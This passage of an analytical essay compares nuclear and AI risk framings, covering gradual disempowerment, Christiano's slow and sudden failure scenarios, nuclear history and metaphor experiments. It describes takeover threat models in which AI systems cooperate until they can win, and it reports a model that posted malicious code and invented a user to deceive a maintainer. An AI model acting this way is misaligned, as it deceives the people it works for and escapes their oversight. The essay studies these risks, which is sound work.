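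Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack replaced one nuclear comparison with a better one, so they were objecting to a particular image of nuclear danger. Nuclear winter is a good model for Kasirzadeh's cascading failures. It is a worse model for a slow loss of control, because it begins with a war and would be obviously disastrous, while a slow loss of control could look like prosperity.

### How people could lose control without a takeover

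Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a process that needs no war or cyberattack. It begins when institutions stop depending on people. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think dependence matters more. For example, a customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and because the customer earned wages too. Nobody had to design this system to benefit people, because it could not run without them.

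Earlier machines left this dependence in place because they took over narrow tasks and people moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. AI may be able to do both. Human skills could start to decline before AI is good enough to replace everyone, because students who expect machines to take over a profession have less reason to spend years training for it, and employers have less reason to train them.

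At first, most people might get richer. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. People could then still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have less and less say over what the economy produced. In a worse version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods become too expensive.

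States depend on people for administration and force as well as taxes. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey an order to fire on a crowd, and sometimes they refuse. An automated army or police force would not refuse, and automated surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so have less need to please taxpayers.

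Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruined the communities that believed it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now also write, choose and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

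Using one institution to repair another could further weaken people's control. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for money while it no longer depended on their taxes. It would have more power over them and less reason to listen to them. If they also asked it to protect them from AI propaganda, it would gain control over what they read. All this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions will not be enough to prevent it.

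The weakest step in the argument is the inference that governments will stop serving people once they need them less. Governments already look after many people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is one of the most democratic countries. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people can protect their influence if they secure it early. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so we cannot infer from it what would happen in a state that needed neither.

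The three threat models call for different warning signs and different institutions.

| Threat model | Is there a single event? | What to watch | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | Yes, when an AI system seizes control | Dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour in tests | Central control over the most advanced development |
| Accumulative risk | Yes, when a shock hits a weakened society | Failures that spread between sectors | Many regulators who share information |
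| Gradual disempowerment | None needed | How much of the economy and government runs without people | Stronger human influence while people still have leverage |

Kasirzadeh compares controls for decisive risk to nuclear non-proliferation, and monitoring for accumulative risk to financial regulation. A government that models its AI institutions on nuclear ones may therefore end up treating AI risk as decisive without having chosen to.

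### Labour's share of American income

The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the easiest to check, because governments measure how much income goes to workers. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits made up around 58% of gross domestic income in 1970, but only roughly 51 or 52% in recent years.

The theory predicts a fall, but this one proves very little because much of it came before companies began using AI widely. Economists have attributed the fall to weaker unions, foreign competition and the growing power of large companies, among other causes. The figure of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use cannot be compared directly with these numbers because it also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

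Total pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. If the economy grows by 10% and labour's share falls from 52% to 50%, total pay rises by nearly 6%. And income is only one source of influence, since people with falling wages can still vote.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest more direct measures. They would track AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. If all of these rose while voters found it harder to change policy, the case for the gradual disempowerment thesis would be much stronger.

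### Do sudden scenarios dominate?

Kasirzadeh describes sudden takeover as the predominant story about existential risk from AI, though she gives no figures and notes that a growing number of scholars do not share that view. Kulveit and colleagues similarly write that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work in the field. The philosopher Petr Jedlička, who criticises gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?*, also treats rapid takeover as the conventional account. Agreement between people on opposite sides is some evidence that this account is dominant. But all of them rely on a few famous authors, including Bostrom and Ord, who may not be typical.

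Even famous authors discussed slow scenarios. In 2002 Nick Bostrom named some of his categories of existential risk after T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper rather than a bang. In one of his whimpers, evolution gradually erodes human potential or values. He wrote, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, that this might take a long time but still matter for policy, because near-term choices could make it inevitable. But he classed "badly programmed superintelligence" as a bang, along with nuclear holocaust.

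Paul Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he wrote that a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone is "probably not what failure will look like". He then described a slow failure and a sudden one, borrowing the same words to call them a whimper and a bang.

The slow failure would happen because machine learning makes it easier to reach goals that people can measure. A police force wants to prevent crime, but it can measure only reported crime. With a powerful enough system, it could reduce reports by hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers, and legislators could appear to solve problems while making them harder to see. People would notice and fix some of these failures until the systems became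 too complicated to understand. Many people would get richer in the meantime, and well-informed people would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

The sudden failure begins with AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well. Such systems make themselves useful while people can still stop them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack leaves society too weak to recover if many automated systems fail together, and the systems no longer gain anything by cooperating. For example, an automated army might ignore its generals' orders.

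Christiano thought the two failures would interact. In the comments below the post, he added that the slow phase might look short from outside, perhaps a year or so. He had focused on it because it was people's last chance to prevent disaster. In an AXRP podcast interview (2021), he imagined people delegating the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, people could not take it back, because AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world and would not want them to. If he is right, a gradual loss of control makes a sudden takeover possible, so researchers need to study the two together to understand either.

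Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, complained in the comments that a Vox article had presented Christiano's scenarios as if they involved no armed takeover. Christiano agreed that he had not made clear how the scenarios end. In this case, the press made an AI catastrophe sound more gradual than Christiano had intended.

Other researchers have predicted slow catastrophes in detail. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance, on top of other risks from AI, that humanity will gradually give up control to AI and die out as a result. In his account, automated industries become able to sustain themselves without people, who then die from pollution, loss of resources or war.

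Survey evidence is also mixed. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey with replies from 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked which scenario was most likely to be responsible if AI had caused an existential catastrophe. The options included a takeover by a superintelligence, both of the failures Christiano described, war and misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario came out far ahead.

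A much larger survey by Katja Grace and several colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), drew replies from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. For six of the listed scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control and growing inequality, more than half of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. These are closer to the elements of Kasirzadeh's scenario than to a sudden takeover. But the survey's questions about the worst outcomes combined extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so the answers don't show how quickly people expected those outcomes to arrive.

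Both surveys measured opinion, and researchers can take a danger seriously without working on it. How funders divide their grants and which scenarios researchers study would be better measures of attention. On this evidence, sudden scenarios plausibly dominate the best-known books and papers, but it is much less certain that they dominate researchers' beliefs.

### Did the bomb put them there?

Kasirzadeh summarises arguments for the risk of sudden takeover that don't depend on the nuclear comparison. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so making AI smarter does not automatically make it kinder. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, many different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make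 paperclips gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

The takeover in these arguments is sudden for strategic reasons. A system that resists too early will lose, so it has reason to cooperate until it expects to win. A human conspirator planning a coup would wait for the same reason. Pointing out that AI is unlike a bomb therefore doesn't answer these arguments, though critics can still dispute whether AI systems will have goals that would motivate a takeover, or whether one system could get far enough ahead of the rest of the world to succeed.

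Christiano's change of mind is a useful test because he had long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit arm, which oversees the company.

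In Toronto that November, he opened the first of three public lectures by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but that human self-determination would be over even if they did not. In an interview published a few days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

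Constantin's reported reasons came from AI research. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his concern that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat. He gave the example of an Anthropic model that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, posted malicious code to a real software project to complete its task. When one of the project's maintainers got in the way, the model invented a user to help persuade him that the change was reasonable. Constantin also said he had been struck by hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month.

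These reasons may not be enough. A model that lies to finish a task might not try to take over the world, and success in mathematics may not carry over to defeating an army. But those are questions about training and ability, and the strength of Christiano's case does not depend on the nuclear comparison.

The history of fiction also makes the causal claim doubtful. Writers could imagine a sudden machine revolt before the bomb existed. Karel Čapek wrote *R.U.R.*, a play in which robots rise up and kill almost everyone, in 1920, 25 years before Hiroshima. Nor did thinking about the bomb always lead writers to imagine a revolt. Jack Williamson had the atomic bomb in mind when he wrote *With Folded Hands*, but his story is about machines that protect people so closely that people lose their freedom.

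The gradual loss of human influence was not among the main problems in the research that Hatz reviewed, which is some evidence on the other side. But people who already fear a sudden catastrophe may be more likely to turn to nuclear history for advice. Experiments that test whether a comparison changes readers' beliefs cannot show how researchers formed their views decades ago.

The most plausible version of the claim is that nuclear imagery helped spread a fear of sudden takeover that researchers had mostly reached through arguments about goals and capabilities. A politician with five minutes for AI can understand a bomb, but it takes longer to explain why a government might stop listening to people whose taxes it no longer needs, and that idea is also hard to illustrate.

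### Would people fight back?

If gradual scenarios get less attention, it may be because they are less convincing. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly any effective opposition. Their models are full of positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but leave out negative feedback, in which a loss provokes people into reversing it.

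Jedlička's examples begin with the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He thinks this resistance could grow because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier generations. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost out to it.

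Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate. Some countries might adopt AI slowly or restrict it heavily. People could also act before the technology is ready, because they expect it. Jedlička calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". It could make a prediction of disempowerment self-defeating, as when a flood warning leads people to build a dam.

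Jedlička wants scenarios like Kasirzadeh's to include the possibility that protesters force governments to change course. Her scenario is a partial answer, since it includes mass protests, riots and wars, but they come after the blackout and only make the collapse worse. She does not consider that protesters might succeed ten years earlier.

Kulveit and colleagues have a better reply because they explain why resistance might fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories spread anyway. Later workers did much better through unions and the vote, but a strike is powerful only when the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI while studios still needed people to write scripts. If AI removes that need, workers will lose leverage when they most want to use it. Countries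 that hold back on AI may also fall behind less cautious rivals in wealth and power.

On this reply, the outcome depends on whether people resist early enough, and Jedlička may be right that they will. Competitive pressure is also weaker than Kulveit and colleagues sometimes imply. Rich countries have protected inefficient farms for generations without being destroyed by countries that do not. Disempowerment has to become global and permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, so a few large countries that kept people in charge and remained secure could prevent one.

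Conflict could also make matters worse. A government facing riots has an extra reason to automate its police, and one facing a war has a reason to automate its army. In another of his November lectures, Christiano argued that a hostile AI system could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thought ordinary people might not be able to tell an AI system out of control from a government abusing one. This danger comes from systems that plan to take power, which gradual disempowerment does not require, but it suggests that a divided society would find such systems harder to stop.

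Jedlička accepts that AI systems might still attempt a takeover, and that society might follow the gradual path for years before people suddenly revolted. His criticism therefore gives little support to the view that either danger is imaginary, but it does undermine the idea of a smooth decline. A slow loss of control would probably include strikes, bans and elections fought over AI, and some of this resistance might succeed.

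### Is the emphasis a mistake?

There are good reasons to give sudden takeover priority. If Christiano is even roughly right about the next three years, people may have very little time to prevent it, whereas they could notice and correct some of the damage from a gradual loss of control. Researchers can also run useful experiments on it now, such as testing whether a model deceives its supervisors, while it is much harder to test whether a civilisation is losing influence over its own institutions.

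But the best use of extra effort depends on what people are already doing. Suppose takeover is twice as likely as gradual disempowerment, but ninety researchers work on takeover and only ten on gradual disempowerment. The next researcher might achieve more by joining the ten, even if takeover should remain the higher priority overall.

Focusing on a single event can also lead people to misread the evidence. Some AI laws define a catastrophe by the deaths or damage from one incident, so a long series of small losses might never qualify. A company could pass every test for dangerous abilities while its customers handed over one decision after another. Officials waiting for an attack might take those test results as proof that everything was going well.

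Some precautions would help against both dangers. If people keep the ability to run power grids, armies and public services without AI, a hostile system has less to seize and citizens keep more of their bargaining power. Other precautions would reduce one danger but increase the other. To prevent a takeover, a government might put all advanced AI into one secret, heavily guarded project, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. If the project succeeded, a few officials would control systems that could replace most workers, soldiers and civil servants, and the government would have less reason to care what anyone else wanted.

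## Which slow harms in nuclear history does the image of the bomb leave out?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but nuclear weapons have continued to hurt people, mostly slowly, through fallout, mining and the loss of homes. Some scholars add that the bomb quietly moved power from voters to presidents. The image of a single mushroom cloud leaves out nearly all of this, so critics who accuse nuclear framing of favouring sudden catastrophe may have a better case against that image than against nuclear history itself.

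### How one explosion came to stand for the rest

People were imagining nuclear explosions decades before anyone knew how to cause one. Spencer Weart's *Images of nuclear energy* (1991) begins the story in 1901, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements. Soddy called this transmutation, the alchemists' word, and Rutherford told him to stop in case people took them for alchemists. The old associations persisted anyway, and Soddy was soon telling the public that whoever released the energy in atoms could destroy the Earth or turn it into a Garden of Eden. After the first news of Hiroshima, people talked about doomsday and Frankenstein before they had an accurate account of what had happened.

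Weart calls nuclear energy a "condensed symbol", meaning it came to stand for many other things people feared, including modern war in general. In March 1945 American firebombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, but the atomic bomb became the emblem of destruction from the air. Scientists encouraged this association because they hoped frightened people would prevent another war. One group at Los Alamos sent the mayors of 42 cities lumps of sand fused by the first atomic test.

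Hariman and Lucaites observe in *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future* that photographs of the mushroom cloud show a tall, nearly symmetrical column against the sky and none of the people underneath. In the 1950s and 1960s, magazines such as *Life* printed hundreds of pictures of test explosions but seldom showed the bomb's victims. They also printed pictures of orderly control rooms and technicians, and together these images made the bomb look both magnificent and under control.

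But the explosion did not always dominate public fears. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* (Gordin, 2012), a review of a later book by Weart, reports Weart's view that nuclear fear escalated after an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, not after Hiroshima. Fallout, the radioactive dust from the test, sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. For several years, people in many countries protested against fallout, which was invisible, spread everywhere and might take decades to cause harm. Some mothers worried about giving their children fresh milk. After the 1963 treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, the protests faded while the arms race continued.

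Weart thought that the fear of fallout was partly a fear of nuclear war. Even so, the protests show that people can take a slow nuclear harm seriously when it gets into their own food. The protesters paid less attention to the places where most of the fallout had landed.

### Exile in the Marshall Islands

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, between 1946 and 1958. The United Nations human rights office's report *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (OHCHR, 2024) compares their combined power to detonating one Hiroshima bomb every day for nearly twenty years.

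The harm to the people of Bikini Atoll began before the first nuclear test there. In March 1946 American officials moved 167 people off the atoll, asking them to leave temporarily for "the good of mankind". They went hungry on the first island they reached, and in 1948 the Americans settled them on Kili, which has no lagoon to fish in. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable again, and some families went home. In 1978 they had to leave again because radioactive caesium was building up in their bodies.

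Castle Bravo, the 1954 test that frightened the world, was the largest the United States ever carried out. Fallout drifted onto inhabited atolls, where children reportedly played in what looked like snow. The Americans took two or three days to evacuate three of the atolls. They never evacuated a fourth, Ailuk, because the risk seemed too small to justify the effort, although they knew people there would receive more than the permitted dose. In 1957 they declared Rongelap, one of the evacuated atolls, perfectly safe, and noted that its returning people would provide "most valuable ecological radiation data on human beings". The islanders asked to leave again in 1985.

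The number of people the fallout made ill is hard to estimate. *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing* (Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2007) reports 30 thyroid cancers diagnosed by screening 3,709 Marshallese born before Castle Bravo. Screening also finds small cancers that would never have caused symptoms, so this count alone cannot show how many cancers the fallout caused. In 2010 Charles Land and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout would cause about 1.6% of all cancers in the exposed population over their lifetimes. Among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae in 1954, the estimate was 55%. The national average makes the harm look small because a few communities suffered most of it.

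Cancer statistics also don't measure the harm of exile. Much of the history is still missing, and according to UN Geneva (2024), the Marshallese raised gaps in information about the tests more often than any other issue.

The islanders tried to stop the tests. In May 1954 they petitioned the UN council that supervised American rule of the islands, and the United States tested another bomb the following week. They petitioned again in 1956, and 49 more tests followed. A tribunal later assessed claims at more than $2.3 billion but had a fund of only $150 million, so no claimant has received full compensation. The United States says it has paid more than $1 billion, adjusted for inflation, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. Its 1986 agreement with the islands is worded as a full settlement.

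### Uranium miners

The image of the bomb leaves out the danger that uranium miners faced from radiation. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that turns into solid particles within days. Miners breathe in these particles, which stick to their lungs and damage the surrounding cells with radiation.

*Once Upon a Mine* recounts that researchers had noticed high rates of lung cancer among European miners by 1879 and suspected radiation by the 1930s. The Navajo homeland in the south-western United States contained large uranium deposits, and when the American bomb programme needed uranium, companies hired thousands of Navajo men to mine it without telling them about the danger. George Tutt, one of the miners, remembered being glad of a job he could walk to. The US Public Health Service began studying the miners in 1950, but its doctors did not warn them either, partly because the companies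 might then have barred the doctors from the mines.

Frank Gilliland and colleagues found in 2000 that 63 of 94 Navajo men who developed lung cancer between 1969 and 1993 had mined uranium. Few Navajo smoked, so the effect of mining was unusually clear. *Radon exposure and lung cancer* describes a wider group of 3,469 New Mexico miners, in which the men with the highest exposures had about twelve times the lung cancer risk of those with the lowest. Adjusting for smoking made little difference. The highest group had only four cases, so the twelvefold figure could easily be wrong, but risk rose across most of the groups in between.

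Radon in uranium mines caused lung cancer only years after exposure, which made the danger easy to ignore. Grosche, Kreuzer and colleagues (2006), in *Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners*, followed 59,001 former employees of Wismut, the East German company that supplied uranium to the Soviet Union. By the end of 1998, 2,388 had died of lung cancer, though radon did not cause every case. The extra risk from a given exposure was greatest 15 to 24 years later, so a mine could seem safe for a decade while its workers received doses that would eventually kill some of them.

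*Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery* describes an analysis of eleven studies, covering more than 60,000 miners, in which lung cancer risk rose linearly with exposure. Each extra month underground added a little more risk, so the miners had no abrupt change to watch for like the one when a reactor passes its critical point. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1990, forty years after the Public Health Service began its study.

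### False alarms and a risk that adds up

Warning systems have created a danger of false alarms, which harm no one in most years. The 1979 alarm, when NORAD's computers displayed a training scenario as a real attack, was one of many. In 1960 the rising moon set off a missile warning at an American radar in Greenland. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip made American screens show hundreds of Soviet missiles that didn't exist, and bomber crews started their engines. Over eighteen months in 1979 and 1980, about 150 alarms were serious enough that American officers considered whether an attack was under way.

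In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. In 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

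People caught the mistake every time, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) the political scientist Scott Sagan documented many little-known close calls and showed that safety devices sometimes caused accidents. Historians still disagree about how close any of these incidents came to war. Petrov, for instance, could not have launched anything himself. We therefore cannot estimate the probability of war by counting near misses, because nobody knows how many would have ended badly if one person had made a different decision.

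The 1% yearly chance of war used earlier is therefore only an illustration. If each year's risk is independent of the others, the chance of avoiding war for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one war is about 39.5%. That chance passes 50% in the 69th year. Halving the yearly risk would reduce the 50-year chance of war to about 22%, though nobody would notice the difference in a typical year.

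The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The world has gone 77 years without one since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 93%. At 1% it is 46%, and at 3% it is 10%. The record is evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The risk has also changed over time, and was surely higher in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in most other months.

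The danger of war builds up in this way without the damage building up too, as it does when a miner breathes radon. But a government that waited for a clear sign of trouble before reducing either danger would act too late.

### Nuclear winter

The cold that would follow a nuclear war may be its deadliest effect, but scientists had studied nuclear explosions for almost four decades before they noticed it. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who had set out to study damage to the ozone layer, calculated that fires after a war could produce enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. The following year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues modelled the resulting cold and called it nuclear winter.

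Cities set on fire by nuclear weapons produce black soot, which absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, and the warm air carries the soot upwards. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere is above the rain and can stay there for years, spreading around the world. Temperatures and rainfall then drop, and crops fail. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill about 360 million people directly and more than five billion through famine.

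The biggest uncertainty is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In the mid-1980s some climate modellers found a milder effect, which they compared to autumn. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the smoke stayed too low to change the climate much. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and several colleagues objected that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Both sides expect severe cooling if enough soot gets that high.

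In 2025 the US National Academies published their first comprehensive study of the environmental effects of nuclear war since 1985. Susan Solomon, one of the study's authors, said the work had made her realise the importance of how smoke rises and how much fuel there is at the targets, according to a May 2026 overview in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. She considered the study's omission of fallout radiation a major limitation. The overview also raised an awkward question for researchers, which is whether finding that some small nuclear wars would not cause a nuclear winter could make leaders more willing to fight one. A scientific panel appointed by the United Nations is due to report in 2027.

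The comparison CISAC summarised between AI and nuclear winter refers to this kind of indirect and uncertain chain of effects. The history of the idea is also a warning, because experts who concentrated on blast and radiation overlooked the smoke for 37 years after Hiroshima, even though nuclear weapons were among the most closely studied machines in the world.

### The bomb and the president

In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argued that the bomb had also damaged American democracy. Powers (2010), in a sympathetic review also titled *Bomb Power*, traced the argument from the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that Harry Truman didn't know about it as vice president. Congress had paid for the bomb without knowing what the money was for. In 1946 it gave the president authority over the weapon, and protecting atomic secrets then required classification rules, security clearances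 and new agencies. Faster missiles left less time to decide, so the state of emergency became permanent. Wills believed that presidents used this emergency to claim other powers, such as starting wars without a declaration from Congress, and that Congress gave way because the president might know something it did not.

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature and philosophy at Harvard, came to the subject from her earlier work on torture. She explained in *Scarry thoughts* (Geographical Imaginations, 2014) that a torture victim consents to nothing, while conventional war involves consent at many levels. Legislators have to authorise a war, and soldiers can refuse to fight. A nuclear attack needs hardly anyone's consent, which is why Gibbons could compare presidents with the heads of AI companies.

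Scarry (2014), in *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, counted ten occasions on which Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon considered using nuclear weapons, most of which the public learned about only later. She concluded that the country's nuclear arsenal is incompatible with its Constitution.

Reviewers accepted much of what Wills wrote about presidential power but doubted that the bomb was responsible. Westbrook (2010), in *Arming the president*, called the bomb a good emblem of the national security state but not its source, and pointed out that the Pentagon opened in 1943, two years before Hiroshima. He thought a more important cause was that many American leaders already believed in the early 1940s that their country's safety depended on keeping order in the rest of the world. Perkovich (2010), in *Book Review*, asked whether the memory of Pearl Harbor and the rivalry with the Soviet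 Union would have strengthened the presidency even without the bomb. He agreed that Congress's power to authorise war is hard to reconcile with a decision a president might have to make in five minutes.

Stephen Holmes, writing in the London Review of Books, added that the executive branch had already grown enormously during the Depression. He also questioned whether Congress and voters would have been more careful than presidents, who often took aggressive positions because they feared looking weak to both. Truman bypassed Congress when he dismissed General MacArthur, who wanted a massive nuclear strike on China.

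Scarry's critics were more worried about her remedy. *Bomb Control* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) argued that her choice between the Constitution and the arsenal was too simple because it overlooked decades of arms control and the dismantling of tens of thousands of warheads. It suggested taking land-based missiles off high alert. Submarines could still retaliate, so a president would have hours or days to consult others.

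Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) separates the losses of democratic control that come from the weapons from those that come from the strategies governments choose. Speed matters only for retaliation. In 1985, American officials estimated that if the Soviet Union attacked Europe, they would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, enough time to consult some legislators. India plans to retaliate after a delay, and other governments could do the same if they accepted a less certain deterrent.

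Deterrence poses a harder problem because it rewards bluffing. A candidate who would never launch has to sound like one who would, so voters cannot tell which they are choosing. Van Buuren also found two limits that no reform could remove: nobody can reverse a nuclear war once it starts, and many of the people it would kill have no vote in the country that starts it. Similarly, the Marshall Islanders could petition against the tests in 1954 but could not vote against the government responsible for them.

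### Losing influence while the state still needs soldiers

The history Wills and Scarry describe partly resembles gradual disempowerment. Congress handed over the launch decision by passing a law, later presidents had plausible reasons for wanting more secrecy, and ordinary life went on. But the change followed two real explosions, and power went to an elected president rather than to machines. It was also far from a general loss of influence. During the period Wills describes, black Americans in the South won effective protection of their right to vote, and in the 1970s Congress investigated the intelligence agencies and tried to limit the president's power to make war.

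To fight in Vietnam, the US government needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them conscripts, and their families could vote. Opposition to the draft helped to end it in 1973. Protesters never gained similar influence over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which requires only a president's order and a few officers to carry it out. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people keep their influence where a state depends on them. But it is only one country's experience, and secrecy and the short time available for a launch decision may explain the difference just as well.

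## Do comparisons change what people believe about AI?

If the image of an explosion hides slow harms, people who hear AI compared to nuclear weapons should expect a different kind of danger than people who don't. Psychologists can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same text with different comparisons. No well-known experiment has done this with the nuclear comparison. The closest evidence comes from experiments about crime, studies of other ways of describing AI, and a political scientist's study of whether analogies influenced American decisions in Vietnam.

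### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiment on metaphor and policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When the students suggested what the city should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools.

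In a second experiment, changing a single word in the first sentence produced a similar gap, with 71% of one group favouring enforcement against 54% of the other. Very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics instead. Thinking about beasts or viruses was not enough to produce the gap. When participants gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, 64% of one group and 65% of the other favoured enforcement.

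The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. In two further experiments, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group wanted to look into police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. When it came in the last sentence, it made no detectable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, a headline that compares AI to the bomb may influence readers more than the same comparison at the end of the article.

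Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had participants choose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four versions of that study, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a group that read about crime as a "problem", without a metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people their preferences before they read the text. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, but the metaphor made no detectable difference.

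Their largest experiment had 1,026 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting even a small effect. They scored each person's top two policies from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). The averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the plain problem.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that this analysis put one policy in the wrong category. In 2011 people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement, but in 2014 a new group of 242 people rated them as closer to reform. Among people in the largest experiment who read the original text, the virus group had chosen enforcement first more often than the beast group, by 58% to 52%. When neighbourhood watch was counted as reform instead, the beast group chose enforcement first more often, by about five percentage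 points. The new ratings were a good reason to reclassify the policy, but the effect is not very secure if its direction depends on how one policy is classified.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a new experiment that gave 521 people only two options, police patrols or school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. They reported that people's choices matched their metaphor more than half the time, with a p-value of 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 4% of the time. But comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, which most psychologists would not count as significant. Republicans and Democrats differed by about 22 points, roughly three times the difference between the metaphor groups.

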